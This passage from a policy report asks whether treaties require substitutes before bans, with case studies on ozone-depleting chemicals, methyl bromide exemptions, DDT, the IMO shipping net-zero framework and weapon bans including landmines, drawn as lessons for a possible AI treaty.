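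Both men could accept a remark by the political scientist Karen Litfin that Pielke quotes. She compared the case to the chicken and the egg, since substitutes could not appear without regulation but, in many people's minds, "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation". Regulation could come first because it needed only that promise, which DuPont's old research had supplied by 1986. The substitutes themselves did need regulation, and the timing of DuPont's research fits this well, since the company worked on them when regulation threatened in the 1970s, stopped when the threat faded, and started again when it returned.

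Governments agreed to the 1987 limit on CFCs before the main substitutes were available. The full ban depended more on substitutes, and governments agreed to it in 1990, after they had seen the main ones take shape. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush said that the United States would phase out CFCs by 2000 "provided that safe substitutes are available". That same year a UN panel of technical experts concluded that existing technology could cut the use of the main CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. Falkner argues that companies' technical decisions determined the pace of the phase-out from then on. The European Community wanted to end production by 1997, after the German producer Hoechst had said that it could stop early. DuPont doubted that 1997 was feasible, and the United States insisted on 2000, which became the agreed date.

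Pielke also argued that if firms really solved the problem within about three years of feeling pressure, it must have been an easy one. That goes too far, because nobody knew in 1987 that it would be easy, and DuPont had forecast the opposite. But the chemists did know which family of molecules to search, and governments had good reason to expect the search to produce something usable. The case shows that a limit can turn a promising candidate into a product, but it is much weaker evidence that a limit can produce a substitute where nobody has a candidate.

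### What DuPont stood to gain

A limit could be good business for a company that expected to lead the market in substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe describe how CFCs had become a poor product for DuPont. The loss of the American spray-can market left producers with too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. The substitutes would be specialised chemicals that only a few large firms could make and that would sell at higher margins. But no one would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs, which were cheaper.

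DuPont also had reason to prefer a treaty to a national law. It and other American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while European rivals kept selling. An international limit would bind those rivals too. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting coalition with environmental groups "the green and the greedy". In Harstad's theory, a government that prepares a substitute early weakens its own bargaining position, whereas DuPont's early work on substitutes gave it a reason to want negotiations to succeed.

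Company officials gave a different account. One testified to Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week when DuPont decided to leave the CFC business. Parson also thinks scientific evidence, rather than the state of the alternatives, led the industry to accept a mild limit in 1986. Motives are hard to determine here because the science and the prospect of profit both favored the same choice. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could afford to leave the business for either reason.

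The commercial explanation shows why DuPont would accept some international control, but not why the cuts were so deep or so fast. DuPont wanted a transition lasting 20 to 30 years and got a 50% cut in about ten years. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, it backed the Protocol partly because stricter American rules looked like the alternative. The company's interest helped to remove an obstacle, but the pressure for deep cuts came from the American negotiators, the EPA and environmental groups.

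Some of DuPont's competitors suspected that it had a secret breakthrough and that the American delegation was pushing the treaty to exploit it. Parson traces the printed version of this story to a 1993 article in *International Environmental Affairs*, based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. This description fits Maxwell and Sanford Weiner's article from that year on the British response to ozone depletion. Maxwell and Briscoe's 1997 account is more careful, presenting the breakthrough as something European producers feared and describing DuPont's actual progress as limited. Dugoua's monthly patent counts also give the story little support.

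### Penalties for staying out, payments for coming in

Substitutes were only one of the things that made joining worthwhile. The United States also expected a large benefit from its own participation, which is b in the previous section's joining condition. In 1987 the EPA estimated that the gains, mostly from cancers avoided, would far exceed the cost to industry. The treaty then added a penalty, t, and a payment, s.

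Treaty members penalized non-members by restricting trade with them in ozone-depleting chemicals and in products that contained these chemicals. Members also threatened to ban imports from non-members of products made with the chemicals, which could include circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, even if no CFCs remained on them. These measures made it harder for a country to profit by staying out and taking over production that others had given up. The threat was serious because almost all the countries that produced CFCs had signed. In Thailand, according to Andersen and colleagues, 80% to 90% of the ozone-depleting solvents went into making multinational companies' products for export, so a ban on such goods would have hurt the factories that used the solvents.

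Economists, including Barrett, have credited the trade measures with solving the treaty's enforcement problem. The measures probably encouraged research as well. Dugoua argues that they persuaded firms that the limits were real and that competitors elsewhere would face the same limits. A company is more likely to spend millions on a costlier chemical if nobody can undercut it with the old one.

Developing countries objected to paying for a problem that others had caused, since industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of the world's CFCs. But developing countries' own use was growing quickly, and the treaty would eventually fail without them. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra cost of switching for developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person. Richer governments also promised to help with access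 to the new technology, though they refused to make their companies license it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that developing countries accepted limits only once they had assurances about access to the technology. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Protocol.

The fund paid the extra cost of switching to a substitute, so factories needed a substitute to switch to, and a cheaper one meant a smaller bill for donors. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that rich countries could afford to pay poorer ones to join in large part because substitutes were available or likely. The same payments would have achieved much less in 1981, when producers had given up on substitutes.

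## What happens when a substitute is missing, or does harm of its own?

In 1992, five years after the ozone treaty was signed in Montreal, its members agreed to freeze production of methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that destroys ozone. Farmers inject it into soil before planting to kill weeds, worms and diseases. The United States had used 25,528 tonnes in 1991, according to the EPA's *Other Regulatory Information*. That was close to 40% of the world total, and about half of it went on Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. DuPont could hope to profit from whatever replaced CFCs, but the makers of methyl bromide had no replacement to sell and could only lose from a ban. Some of them sat on the committee that advised governments about alternatives.

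### Exemptions for strawberries

In 1997 the members agreed to end production and imports of methyl bromide by 2005 in industrialised countries and by 2015 in developing ones. They also agreed how a government could request more for a "critical use". The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) sets out the test. The government had to determine that losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and that users had no technically and economically feasible alternative that was safe enough and suited to their crops and circumstances. Even then, members would allow new production only if users were keeping emissions low, existing stocks could not meet the need, and research on alternatives was under way.

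Each request named a crop or product and a quantity. A specialist committee reviewed it, questioned the government if necessary, and recommended granting all, part or none of the amount. The members then decided at a meeting. The committee could judge whether an alternative would work, but the government seeking the exemption decided for itself whether the market disruption was real. The rule for CFCs was much stricter. It exempted only uses that were necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, so strawberry growing would have been very unlikely to qualify.

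For 2005, the first year of the ban, members approved 86% of what industrialised countries requested. Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that these countries won their extensions by arguing that no economically viable substitute existed. The American exemption equalled 37% of the country's 1991 use.

| Year | Requested (tonnes) | Approved (tonnes) | Of which United States | Of which European Community |
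|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 | 4,393 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 5,356 | 245 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 | 0 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 442 | 0 |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 | 0 |

*Industrialised countries only.*

Whether growers lacked a substitute depended on whose costs counted. In 1998 the specialist committee reported alternatives for 95% of uses, and in 2003 it judged them workable for strawberries and tomatoes. The American government answered with local field trials and economic estimates, partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission, that some growers would lose sales to foreign competitors. Both sides could have been right, because an alternative may work well enough for the world's strawberry supply and still ruin a particular farm. The critical-use test gave weight to the farm's losses. The United States also had leverage,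 and at the 2003 meeting in Nairobi its delegation warned that a refusal could break up the domestic coalition behind the treaty.

The early exemptions were also larger than growers needed. In 2005 American users used 7,170 of the 9,553 tonnes they were allowed, and Europeans used 2,530 of 4,393. American companies had held almost 13,000 tonnes in stock the year before, more than the American exemption, although the rules required governments to draw on stocks first. The panel points out that stocks are private property and that their owners may not make them available to the growers who need them. Europe also grows strawberries and tomatoes, yet its exemptions ended after 2008, while the American ones lasted through 2016. Soils and pesticide laws differ between the two, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole eight-year gap.

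An exemption of this kind rewards growers for reporting that nothing else works, because a grower who finds an alternative that works loses the right to use the old gas. This resembles the hold-up problem, in which a government improves its bargaining position by having no substitute ready. MIRI's draft treaty on AI allows supervised exceptions for uses such as medicine, which could invite similar claims that there is no alternative.

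The members did put some pressure on governments to give up the gas, requiring them to reapply, show evidence of research and, from 2006, submit a national plan for ending its use. The committee used the last approved amount as its starting point. By 2016 the approved total for industrialised countries had fallen 98% from its 2005 level. Actual use may have fallen more slowly, since the panel suspects that countries still hold about 1,000 tonnes in unreported stocks.

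The only methyl bromide exemption for 2025 went to a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Nurseries elsewhere had switched to other fumigants, but the provincial government would not allow these because it feared they would contaminate the groundwater. The grower's remaining option was to raise plants indoors without soil. Canada aimed to stop requesting methyl bromide by 2026.

Governments never set an end date for one other use, fumigating traded goods to stop pests from crossing borders, and countries don't have to justify it each year. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) puts this use at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, some 2,800 times the Canadian exemption. Importing countries often require fumigation, which may partly explain why this use is still large. But the exemption that governments had to keep justifying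 has almost disappeared.

### DDT where malaria is common

DDT users had a more serious claim to an exemption. By the time governments negotiated the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, most countries had stopped farmers from spraying this insecticide on crops, because it lasts for years and builds up in animals. But malaria programmes still sprayed it on the inside walls of houses. It was cheap, and one treatment could work for six months or more. Some environmental groups wanted a firm end date, but malaria specialists objected that people in poor countries would die as a result.

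In 1996 South Africa replaced DDT with pyrethroids, another family of insecticides. A mosquito species that could survive pyrethroids then returned, and reported malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. The country went back to DDT that year, and cases fell steeply, though a better malaria drug also helped. Governments finished negotiating the convention in Johannesburg in December 2000.

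Governments adopted the convention in 2001, and it took effect in 2004. It bans DDT for nearly everything except controlling disease-carrying insects. A country may use DDT against these insects if it follows World Health Organization guidelines and lacks "locally safe, effective and affordable alternatives". It must notify the other members and report on its use every three years. The members regularly review whether anyone still needs DDT, but they have set no date for ending its use.

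The word "locally" matters because a substitute that works in one district may fail in the next if the mosquitoes there are resistant. It can also stop working later, so governments have to keep checking. World use of DDT for disease control was roughly 5,000 tonnes a year when governments agreed the treaty and a little under 4,000 in 2014, most of it in India. That decline is much slower than methyl bromide's, but it is easier to defend because refusing an exemption may lead to an epidemic.

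Neither gap in the supply of substitutes prevented a treaty. Governments banned the uses they could replace and allowed others to continue, so countries could join before finding substitutes for the most difficult uses. These cases weaken the claim that substitutes must come first, but they don't refute it. Governments accepted a general ban before every user had an alternative, though they postponed it for the users who said they had none.

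### A replacement that warmed the climate

Chemical companies replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners with two related families of chemicals, both of which are strong greenhouse gases. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) also damage the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs do. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), such as the HFC-134a that DuPont developed for car air conditioners, contain no chlorine and do little damage to the ozone layer.

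This was foreseeable. Andersen and colleagues date the first warning that CFCs heat the climate to 1975, more than a decade before the treaty. In 1992, Talbot wrote in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that the two substitute families had one-third to two-thirds the warming effect of CFC-11, a common CFC. DuPont and Allied Signal, another American producer, were then promoting the substitutes as the long-term solution.

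Switching from CFCs to HFCs still helped, because a kilogram of HFCs did less harm to the ozone layer, and usually to the climate, than a kilogram of CFCs. But HFC use grew as hundreds of millions of people in warm countries began to buy air conditioners. In 2009 a team led by the scientist Guus Velders projected that, without new limits, HFC emissions in 2050 could have a warming effect equal to 9% to 19% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Andersen and colleagues credit that work with motivating the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, in which the ozone treaty's members agreed to restrict HFCs.

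Under the amendment, industrialised countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut them by 80%, and a smaller group, mainly hot countries, has slightly longer. Governments were still joining in August 2026, when Madagascar ratified.

Replacements for HFC-134a were further along in 2016 than HFC-134a itself had been in 1987. One option was the hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), another family of fluorinated chemicals, which break down in the air within days or weeks. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, while a kilogram of HFO-1234yf, the HFO used in car air conditioners, warms it at most a few times as much. Carmakers were already fitting HFO-1234yf, partly because a 2006 European law was forcing HFC-134a out of new cars. Older, unpatented refrigerants were also available. Isobutane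 already cooled many household refrigerators, though it is flammable. Shops and factories could use ammonia, which is toxic, or carbon dioxide, which needs high pressure.

Honeywell and DuPont had together developed HFO-1234yf, a substitute for HFCs. Allied Signal had become Honeywell through a merger, and DuPont had moved its refrigerants into a new firm, Chemours, in 2015. So the two businesses that had promoted HFCs in the early 1990s stood to sell much of what replaced them. As with CFCs, a limit would help them by removing a cheaper competitor. But HFO-1234yf breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which lasts a very long time in water, and scientists still disagree about how much harm the build-up might do.

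Keeping CFCs until someone found a harmless replacement would have been a mistake, because the delay would have damaged both the ozone layer and the climate. But the first negotiators judged substitutes mainly by their effect on the ozone layer. A broader check in 1990 would have identified HFCs as a stopgap, and companies might have built fewer factories and machines around them. The treaty's members were able to address the problem because they could add chemicals by amendment, as they had already done with HCFCs.

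### Ships without enough clean fuel

Governments have found it harder to agree on ships, which produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases. In April 2025 the environment committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved a "net-zero framework". It would set targets for the greenhouse gases emitted per unit of energy a ship uses, including emissions from producing the fuel. Ships that missed the targets would have to pay into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries.

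The committee was due to adopt the framework in October 2025, but its members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. They met again in spring 2026, and Lloyd's Register's *MEPC 84 Summary Report* (2026) found no possible compromise between governments that wanted the framework nearly unchanged and those that preferred a "market readiness approach". The latest session ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote on adoption. Members approved an outline for a new text and will negotiate over it in April 2027. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that the new rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and that ships would have to comply from 2030.

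Clean fuel is scarce. Gao reports that biofuels made up 1.2% of the fuel ships used in 2025, even after their share had more than doubled in a year. The IMO's goal is for fuels with zero or near-zero emissions to supply at least 5% of ships' energy by 2030, but Schuler reported in *IMO Uncertainty Puts Shipping's 2030 Fuel Target at Risk* (2026) that time was running out to meet it. In November nine shipping organisations said in a joint statement that commercially viable fuels of this kind were unavailable for most existing ships (quoted in Ship & Bunker, *Shipping Groups Urge IMO to Ensure Net-Zero Framework Reflects Costs and Availability*, 2026).

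But scarcity can't easily explain why the committee approved the framework in April 2025 and postponed it in October, because fuel supply can hardly have changed much in six months. American pressure did change over that period. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) describes how the United States moved from a general warning in April to a list of possible penalties on the eve of the October meeting, with sanctions, port fees or visa limits for governments that supported the framework. In the joining condition from the theory of treaties, a penalty for staying out makes a state more willing to join, so the American threat to penalize states for joining made them less willing. If four governments had voted to continue instead of adjourning, the vote would have been tied.

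The American objections also go beyond fuel. In November 2026 Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, put the framework's cost at $53 billion to $265 billion a year. Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026) reports that she wanted any alternative to allow natural gas and all biofuels, and to include a review of targets by 2035 in light of the price and supply of fuel. Those demands concern substitutes, but she also ruled out compulsory payments and any fund run by the IMO. Cheap clean fuel would make such payments rarer without removing the objection to an international body collecting them. It might even strengthen another complaint, reported in Argus Media's *US won't accept IMO bunker fuel levy* (2025), that requiring alternative fuels would benefit China.

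The companies that would have to buy the fuel are less hostile. Ship & Bunker's *Shipping Industry Broadly Supports IMO Net-Zero Framework, Report Finds* (2026) describes an analysis by the think tank InfluenceMap, which found that most shipping companies supported the framework's main elements, while oil and gas companies wanted weaker rules that would leave more room for natural gas. Among governments, Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) traces the opposition largely to oil producers, led by the United States and Saudi Arabia. Many oil exporters have no prospect of selling the new fuel, whereas in the ozone talks the most powerful producer of the old chemical expected to sell its replacement.

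American opposition is therefore the better explanation for the adjournment in 2025. The shortage of fuel gave opponents a respectable argument and made the framework look expensive, but it has had more influence on the text that may replace the framework. Members are considering gentler cuts in the first years and regular reviews that would take fuel supply into account. Another proposal, from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, would address the objection to a central fund. Carbon Brief reports that it would let companies invest in clean shipping projects, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying for missing their targets.

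Shipowners meanwhile argue that the fuel won't be available until the rules are in place. Gao reports that when the December session ended, the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said firm rules were urgently needed to unlock billions of dollars of investment in new ships and fuels. If members tie the targets too closely to fuel supply, producers may hold back because the targets could be loosened, and governments could then cite the resulting shortage as a reason to loosen them.

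## Do states give up only weapons they can replace?

Governments might insist on substitutes for weapons even if they compromise over chemicals, because a state without a weapon it needs may lose a war, whereas a strawberry grower without methyl bromide may lose a harvest. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, found eight traits that successful weapon bans have in common, one of which is that armed forces have another way to achieve the same objective. Landmines allow a closer test. In 1997 the United States said it would sign a ban once it had replacements, while 122 other states signed without waiting for them.

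### What successful bans have in common

Crootof, a legal scholar, called a ban successful if states enacted it and it limited the weapon's use. The eight traits come from the bans people cite most often in debates about new weapons.

| Trait that helps a ban | Crootof's example |
|---|---|
| The weapon causes needless suffering | An 1868 declaration banned explosive bullets |
| Nobody can aim it or control its effects | Military manuals now give this as their reason for prohibiting biological weapons |
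| It doesn't work very well | Governments restricted bombs from balloons in 1899, but not high-explosive shells |
| Other means can achieve the same objective | Armed forces can use lasers that blind people temporarily instead of permanently |
| The ban is clear and narrow | The Chemical Weapons Convention has a long annex on which chemicals it covers |
| An earlier rule covers something similar | Old prohibitions on poison prepared the way for bans on gas |
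| The public and campaign groups care | Campaigners helped to bring about the landmine ban |
| Enough states commit themselves, including makers and users of the weapon | China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the cluster munitions ban, so its success is uncertain |

Crootof doesn't rank these traits, but some clearly matter less than others. Campaigners say nearly every weapon they oppose causes needless suffering, so the claim doesn't make a ban much more likely. Public concern isn't decisive either, since decades of protest haven't produced a working ban on nuclear weapons.

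Crootof says that a state will be more willing to give up a weapon if another one can do the same job. This claim allows for states that give up a weapon they can't replace. Crootof adds that most failed bans were on weapons that were extremely effective and, at the time, the only way to do certain things.

The evidence that states give up only weapons they can replace is thin. Crootof's appendix covers nine weapons, four with failed bans and five with bans that worked at least partly, and nine cases are too few to separate the effects of eight traits. Effective weapons also tend to be unique, so the four failed bans (on crossbows, aerial bombardment, submarines and nuclear weapons) don't show whether states kept these weapons because they were effective or because they were unique.

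*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) proposes six criteria for judging whether a weapon tolerates or resists regulation: how effective it is, how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds, how far it upsets the social or military order, and how notorious it has become. Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, thinks effectiveness may matter most. Substitutes count as part of effectiveness, not as a separate criterion, because Watts considers a weapon especially effective if it reaches enemies that nothing else can reach. Flame weapons, for example, can kill soldiers deep inside bunkers. Watts thinks this is largely why states have restricted flame weapons near civilians but still allow their use against soldiers, despite long campaigns against these weapons.

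Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, built on both lists and asked whether states want a proposed limit and whether it can work. Whether states want it depends on how they weigh the weapon's military value against its horror and their wish to stop rivals from using it. Whether it can work depends on whether the line is clear, whether armies can stay within it in practice, whether states can check on each other, and how many of them have to agree. A substitute makes a limit more desirable by reducing the banned weapon's value, but it does little to make it more feasible.

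### Five weapons and their alternatives

The ban on blinding lasers seems to fit the substitute explanation best. In 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Lasers that dazzle people for a short time stayed legal, and in 2006 American soldiers in Iraq used them on drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. States also kept lasers that disable optical equipment, even though these may blind someone by accident. By 2015 the agreement had 104 members and no recorded violations, and Crootof thought it might be the most successful weapon ban ever.

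States had a substitute for blinding lasers, but the ban was also easy to accept because they probably weren't giving up much. No army had deployed a blinding laser. Watts cites reports that the US Army had at least ten laser systems in development, but their main purpose seems to have been to defeat sensors. Armies could already stop enemy soldiers by shooting them, and Scharre and Lamberth remark that it isn't obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed.

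The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and kept its nuclear ones. Three years later states agreed on a convention that banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States may have given up its biological weapons because its nuclear weapons could already deter an attack on its cities. But nuclear weapons wouldn't meet the third condition for a substitute, that it be less dangerous than what it replaces.

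Crootof mentions a simpler reason for the United States to give up biological weapons: its officials had concluded that they were of limited military use. Other countries' behaviour also counts against the idea that states gave them up because they had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had plenty of nuclear weapons, yet it secretly expanded its biological programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. Most of the 171 states that had joined by 2015 had no nuclear weapons to fall back on.

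Chemical weapons are harder to explain if states give up only weapons that are useless or replaceable. Scharre and Lamberth argue that gas has obvious military value because even the threat of it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which make it difficult to see, breathe and shoot straight. Both sides used gas extensively in the First World War, but neither side made significant use of it in battle in the Second. By 2015, 190 states had joined a convention that bans possession as well as use. Crootof also says that gas has proved useful. Watts disagrees, arguing that gas mostly terrified or briefly hindered troops and never offered enough advantage to count as effective.

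Both views may be partly right, because the value of gas depends on who else has it. An army gains an advantage if only its enemy has to fight in masks, but most of that advantage disappears once both armies wear them. Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of the restraint to fear of retaliation in kind, and the exceptions fit that explanation. Nazi Germany and Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria used gas only against people who could not respond with it. In the joining condition from the theory of treaties, this fear works like a penalty, and a penalty can take the place of a substitute.

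Limits on submarines failed. Britain, which depended on its navy, tried to get submarines banned in 1899 and again at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, but other governments refused. In treaties of 1930 and 1936, naval powers agreed instead that a submarine must make sure a merchant ship's crew and passengers were safe before sinking it. Surface warships could follow that rule, but submarines had no room for extra people and depended on staying hidden. In the Second World War, every country with submarines except Japan broke the rule. The treaties left navies a lawful way to attack merchant ships by submarine, but it kept so little of the benefit of unrestricted attacks that it was hardly a substitute for them.

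Aerial bombing became harder to give up as aircraft improved. In 1899, when only balloons could drop bombs, governments agreed to a five-year ban that 24 states ratified, including most of the great powers. The Wright brothers had flown an aeroplane by the time diplomats tried to renew the ban in 1907. France, Italy, Japan, Spain and Russia did not ratify the renewal. Aircraft could reach factories and cities far behind the front, which no gun could do. Some restraint lasted into the early months of the Second World War, partly because each side feared retaliation, but both sides later bombed cities deliberately.

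Scharre and Lamberth partly blame the rules themselves, which let militaries keep bombers and submarines for use against permitted targets. Militaries then used them on forbidden ones. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban might have lasted. That is possible, but Britain had twice asked for a complete ban on submarines and failed to get it. Other navies probably found submarines too useful to give up, which may explain both why the rule was weak and why it collapsed.

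### Replaceable, or just not much use?

Suppose a weapon is worth V to a state and the best permitted alternative is worth A. A state that gives up the weapon loses V − A, which is the main part of the cost c in the joining condition. The loss is 1 if V is 10 and A is 9, and also if V is 1 and A is 0. The state would be equally willing to sign both treaties, but only the first depends on a substitute.

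This makes many successful bans poor evidence about AI. A government that expects frontier AI to transform its economy and armed forces puts V very high, so it learns little from a treaty on a weapon that hardly anyone wanted. Better evidence comes from cases in which states gave up something they valued highly, with or without a good alternative.

Spending can help show whether a weapon that a state gave up was useful. An army has to pay for equipment and training to replace a useful weapon, but it has no reason to replace a useless one. Assessments from before the decision also help, because people who already know that a ban succeeded may conclude that the weapon was never much good. Watts and Crootof looked at the same history of gas warfare and disagreed about how useful gas was. Finally, if a state faces a greater threat and wants its old weapon back, the weapon wasn't useless. All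 three kinds of evidence exist for landmines.

### The signature that waited for a substitute

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near. Armies use these mines to delay attacking soldiers and to stop them from clearing a path through anti-tank mines. Many mines stay live long after a war, and in the last quarter of the twentieth century they killed or maimed thousands of civilians. The Ottawa Convention, which 122 states signed in December 1997, prohibits members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. It allows anti-tank mines and charges that a soldier deliberately detonates, such as the American Claymore, so armies had some legal alternatives from the start.

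President Bill Clinton was an early supporter of a ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States did not sign the treaty. It relied on long-lasting mines to defend South Korea, and it had "mixed" systems that scatter anti-tank mines along with anti-personnel mines to protect them. The anti-personnel mines in these systems destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time, and American officials considered them safe enough to keep. The negotiators refused to exempt them because mainly the United States and a few Western European countries owned such mines, and other governments might have asked for their own exceptions. Clinton promised to sign if alternatives for Korea and for the mixed systems could be found by 2006, and the Pentagon began looking for them.

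In *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001), a National Research Council committee assessed the candidate replacements. It defined the jobs that mines did, took existing American mines as a baseline, and scored each alternative on military effectiveness, humanitarian effects, technical risk, changes in tactics and cost. The committee admitted that the scores were subjective, since it had no time for simulations. But it judged the substitutes five years before the deadline, so the outcome could not have influenced its judgment.

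The committee expected a good substitute by 2006 for the mines used to stop soldiers on foot. The Pentagon was developing a system in which sensors would detect an intruder and a soldier would decide whether to fire. With an aggressive programme, this system could match or outperform the old mines by then, and it would endanger fewer civilians and friendly troops. The mixed systems were harder to replace. The best candidate was an anti-tank munition called Hornet, whose kill radius was large enough to do most of what the mixed systems did, but aircraft and artillery couldn't deliver it. The committee concluded that no full equivalent was likely by 2006, and that new tactics alone couldn't make up for the loss of mines without a significantly larger force.

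The Pentagon was considering adding a "battlefield override switch" to the promising system. The switch would let the munitions explode without a soldier's decision, making the substitute a banned mine. The committee proposed developing two versions of the software and letting the president choose. It also warned that some alternatives allowed by the treaty could be less humane than American self-destructing mines. Bombs and other weapons dropped from aircraft, for instance, might leave more unexploded ordnance.

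The Ottawa Convention still encouraged the search for substitutes, although the United States had not joined it. The National Research Council said that nobody would have commissioned its study without the convention. The sensor system, later named Spider, eventually reached American troops, but the United States still did not sign the convention.

| Year | President | Change in American policy | Plan to join? |
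|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Clinton | Promises to stop using stand-alone anti-personnel mines outside Korea after 2003 | In 2006, if alternatives are ready |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Keeps self-destructing mines and starts phasing out long-lasting ones | No |
| 2014 | Obama | Ends production and purchases, then use outside Korea | Eventually |
| 2020 | Trump | Lifts the ban on use outside Korea | No |
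| 2022 | Biden | Restores the ban on use outside Korea | Eventually |
| 2025 | Trump | Allows self-destructing mines anywhere | No |

American landmine policy changed direction whenever the presidency changed party. If missing substitutes had been the main obstacle, it should have moved closer to the treaty as technology improved. According to the law and policy site Just Security, the Obama administration ordered another study of alternatives in June 2014 and said it was "diligently" pursuing solutions that would allow the United States to join. The Pentagon finished that study in 2018, under Donald Trump, and according to Landmine Monitor's *United States*, it became the basis for the looser policy of 2020. HSToday's *Trump Administration Loosens Obama-Era Restrictions on Land Mine Use* quotes the White House as saying that the old restrictions could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage".

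Clinton's condition also shared a weakness with the methyl bromide exemptions. The signature depended on whether the armed forces, which wanted to keep the mines, judged the alternatives good enough. "Similar capabilities" was also a demanding standard. The Pentagon planned to start fielding a replacement for Gator, one of its mixed systems, in 2023, which was 17 years after Clinton's deadline.

Yet the United States gave up most uses of these mines without signing the Mine Ban Treaty. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the country produced no new ones, used them only once (in Afghanistan in 2002), and before 2024 transferred none that the treaty prohibits. For most of that time it fought opponents who had no tanks and could not overrun its positions, so it had little need for minefields. Its restraint in those wars doesn't show that it could have done without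 mines in Korea.

Joe Biden wanted to join the treaty, but the war in Ukraine led him to approve a transfer of anti-personnel mines to the Ukrainians in late 2024. Officials said that Ukraine needed something to slow the Russian advance, according to Mutalov (2024), in *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*. In 2022 Biden had announced a near-global ban on American use and transfers of these mines, as the Quaker lobby group FCNL's *Understanding Landmines* recounts. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* objects that the transfer violated his own policy, and points out that American forces had operated without such mines for almost 30 years.

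In December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the head of the renamed Department of War, rescinded the Biden rules and ordered a review (Department of War 2025). He argues in his memo that mines help a force hold off a larger enemy with fewer soldiers and less ammunition. The attached interim policy lets commanders use mines in any region in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances, provided that the mines destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them. The policy also encourages the armed forces to look for alternatives that would endanger civilians less, so the search for substitutes has continued after the government dropped its plan to sign.

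### Finland buys replacements, then leaves

The 122 states that signed in 1997 did not have the systems the Pentagon was looking for. By September 2000, every NATO member except the United States and Turkey had signed, as had every European Union member except Finland. Several of these signatories had planned to use mines against a Soviet invasion. On its face, this is strong evidence against the claim that states give up only weapons they can replace, since in the Red Cross's judgment, cited by Crootof, states had never before banned a weapon in such widespread use.

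But many signatories had less to lose by 1997. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and most of Western Europe no longer expected a land invasion. Its armies could still use anti-tank mines, artillery and Claymores, and they had American support. Other signatories had seen mines injure their own people for years and may have placed little value on keeping them. So the signatures show that states can agree to a ban before anyone has a full replacement, but not that they would do so under serious threat.

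Finland did expect to need its mines. It shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, and it stayed out of the treaty until it had a plan to replace the mines. It joined in 2012, destroyed about a million mines over the next few years, and bought other systems, including surveillance equipment and charges that soldiers set off themselves. Finnish governments planned to spend a few hundred million euros on the replacements. Landmine Monitor reports that the US Army paid $1.9 million for nearly 80,000 mines in 1990, or about $24 each. A million mines at that price would have cost $24 million, so even after inflation the replacements were several times as expensive as new mines.

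Finland had therefore done roughly what the substitute argument recommends by identifying a valuable weapon, paying for alternatives, and then accepting the limit. Thirteen years later it decided to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined it and had invaded Ukraine in 2022. Finland's withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026, and it plans to produce new mines from 2027.

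The simple arithmetic of V and A can explain how a substitute comes to look inadequate without getting any worse. Suppose that in peacetime mines are worth 10 to Finland and the replacements are worth 9. When an invasion seems more likely, both become more valuable, but not necessarily by the same amount. If mines are now worth 30 and the replacements 20, the loss from giving up mines has risen from 1 to 10. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

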